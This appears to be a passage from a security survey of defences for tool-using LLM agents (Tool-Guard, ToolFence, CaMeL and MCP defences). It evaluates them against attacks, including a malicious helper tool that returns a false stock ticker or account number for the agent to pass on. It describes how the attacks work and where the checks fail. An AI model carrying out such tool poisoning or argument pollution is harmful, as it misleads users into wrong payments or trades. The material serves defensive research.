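In five repeated runs on AgentDojo, attacks against Tool-Guard succeeded 1.5 percent of the time on average with GPT-4o and 0.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Attacks tailored to the defence succeeded at most 2.1 percent of the time. On tasks without an attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. When the researchers removed the two lists but kept the checks, the attack success rate stayed the same, but the completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 72.2 to 55.7 percent.

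The suspicion check would probably accept APLD, because APLD appears in an earlier tool output. The alignment check might catch it, since the model can compare the ticker with the user's question, but only if the model can identify APLD as the wrong ticker for Apple. Even if the check rejected APLD and Tool-Guard planned again, APLD would remain in the earlier outputs and the model could choose it again.

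The experiments don't test this, because they poisoned only descriptions and no tool returned a false value.

ToolFence, by Li, Cao and Xiao, is stricter about which sources can create permissions. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. This model receives only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so an unreviewed tool's description can't create a permission. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each argument. A program without a language model then checks every call against these permissions.

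In the main example for ToolFence, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message proposes the same payment to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so a check on the tool's name would allow the payment. ToolFence blocks it because the recipient doesn't come from the bill.

ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model the researchers tested. The table shows some of the Qwen3-max results.

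| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, MCPTox | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 38.1% | 66.3% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 12.3% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 6.1% | 64.3% |

Much of this protection comes from the rules about arguments. In a test with Llama 3.3 on Agent Security Bench, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. On the subset of 200 tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent and was much faster than CaMeL.

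Whether ToolFence would stop a malicious helper depends on its rule for the argument. In the Apple example, its rules would work as follows.

| Where the ticker may come from | Would ToolFence accept APLD? |
|---|---|
| The exact text of the user's request | No, but it would also reject AAPL if the user wrote only "Apple" |
| The output of Company2Ticker | Yes |
| The output of a different, trusted converter | No, unless that converter also returned APLD |
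| Anywhere | Yes |

The last rule is for arguments that don't affect what the agent has authority to do. The ticker in a news search could easily be one of these, because looking up the wrong company's news doesn't spend money or expose a secret, but a ticker in a stock order would need a stricter rule.

ToolFence could also stop the agent from calling Company2Ticker at all, if the tool weren't on the list of permitted actions. But real tasks often need steps that the first list left out, so a separate language model reviews requests for new permissions. That model could approve Company2Ticker for the same reason the agent wanted it. Without these reviews, the attack success rate in the Llama test barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent.

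Such a check is strongest when the correct value already exists in a source that the user named. In the payment example, a malicious helper might offer to tidy up the account number from the bill and return a different number. ToolFence can compare the two and block the payment. A ticker converter, however, produces a value that wasn't in the user's request. With no other source to compare it with, the check can confirm only that the converter returned it.

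Li, Cao and Xiao report that, in a separate test, ToolFence wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from one task in which the user's own request included the attacker's account number, which the user believed was a new landlord's. The number therefore came from an accepted source, and the researchers consider this an intrinsic limitation of checking where values come from.

Their hardest benchmark, AgentLAB, spreads an attack over several records that an agent reads during a long task. Attacks still succeeded 29.4 percent of the time against ToolFence with Qwen3-max. The researchers found that false options in those records could look like legitimate next steps, and that reviewers could approve overly broad permissions. A malicious helper also relies on looking like a normal part of the work.

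The main experiments with ToolFence covered injected instructions, poisoned descriptions, false memories and these long attacks. They didn't include a helper that returns a false value for another tool to use. A suitable test would have to record which value the victim tool received, because checking a call's arguments can greatly change the measured success rate. When Shaw rescored the same runs, the rate was 21.7 percent if any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2 percent if only calls with the attacker's intended arguments counted.

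### How few defences cover this attack

Rostamzadeh and colleagues checked 13 defences for MCP systems against a list of 49 attacks. They judged from each defence's design, without running it, whether it could reasonably detect, block or limit an attack. None of the 13 covered control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the sequence of tool calls.

Four defences covered what the study calls function dependency injection, which more closely resembles some malicious helpers. In this attack, a malicious server falsely claims that the agent must call certain functions before a target function. Company2Ticker doesn't need such a claim, so a defence that looks for false requirements could still miss it.

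The study also defines "parameter poisoning", in which an attacker secretly changes an argument such as a stock ticker or an account number. This is the nearest match for argument pollution, but the comparison with the 13 defences omits it. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the study's summary of coverage by layer, so the exact counts may be unreliable.

Most of the defences scan tools in advance, monitor their behaviour or restrict access to them. Only two, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, act on the model's decisions about which tools to call and what arguments to supply. A predecessor hijack with argument pollution changes both decisions.

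### Design choices

A developer can also make the attack less likely by limiting which tools an agent can use. Microsoft advises companies to turn off the setting that allows an agent to use every tool on an MCP server and to enable only the ones it needs. The developer then doesn't have to trust the authors of tools that the agent can't use. This advice appears in a post that promotes Microsoft's security products, but following it doesn't require them.

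Leaving out a converter causes problems only when the model can't do the conversion itself. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o-mini supplied the tickers of listed companies correctly without a converter. An agent might not need one if it handles only large companies, but probably does if it covers small or newly listed ones.

The victim tool's developer could remove the need for a helper by making the tool accept plain inputs. If YahooFinance took a company name and found the ticker itself, the model would not need another tool to look it up first. The user already relies on YahooFinance for the news, so this adds no new party to the chain. Names can be ambiguous, though, so the tool would need to return the full name of the company it had chosen.

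Simple inputs wouldn't remove the risk completely. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents also called helpers before DuckDuckGo search and the waiting tool, which both take simple inputs. The tests didn't compare versions of the same tool with different input formats, so they don't show how much a simpler format would help.

If an agent does need a converter, the developer can choose a trusted one and make it the only accepted source of tickers. A system like ToolFence can then enforce this choice. However, the agent would depend heavily on that converter. A fault or compromise in it would affect every task that uses a ticker, and the source check would accept the wrong values.

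User confirmation can catch errors that automatic checks miss, since the user knows which company they meant. But people who are asked often tend to approve requests without much thought. Li, Cao and Xiao cite research from Anthropic in which users accepted the vast majority of permission prompts. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of IsolateGPT, and add that a malicious helper's requests seem reasonable because they fit the task.

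The chance that a confirmation stops a false value is

P(stopped) = P(user reads the request) × P(user recognises the error, if they read it).

In a hypothetical example where users carefully read 20 percent of confirmation requests and recognise half of the errors in those, confirmation stops 10 percent of false values. Users might read a larger share carefully if they received fewer requests. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as account changes and sharing data outside the company, so routine lookups would not need approval.

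The second probability depends on what the request contains. A request to approve an order for ten shares of APLD would mean little to someone who doesn't know tickers. If the order tool looked up the company's name itself and displayed "Applied Digital", a user who had asked for Apple would be much more likely to notice the mistake.
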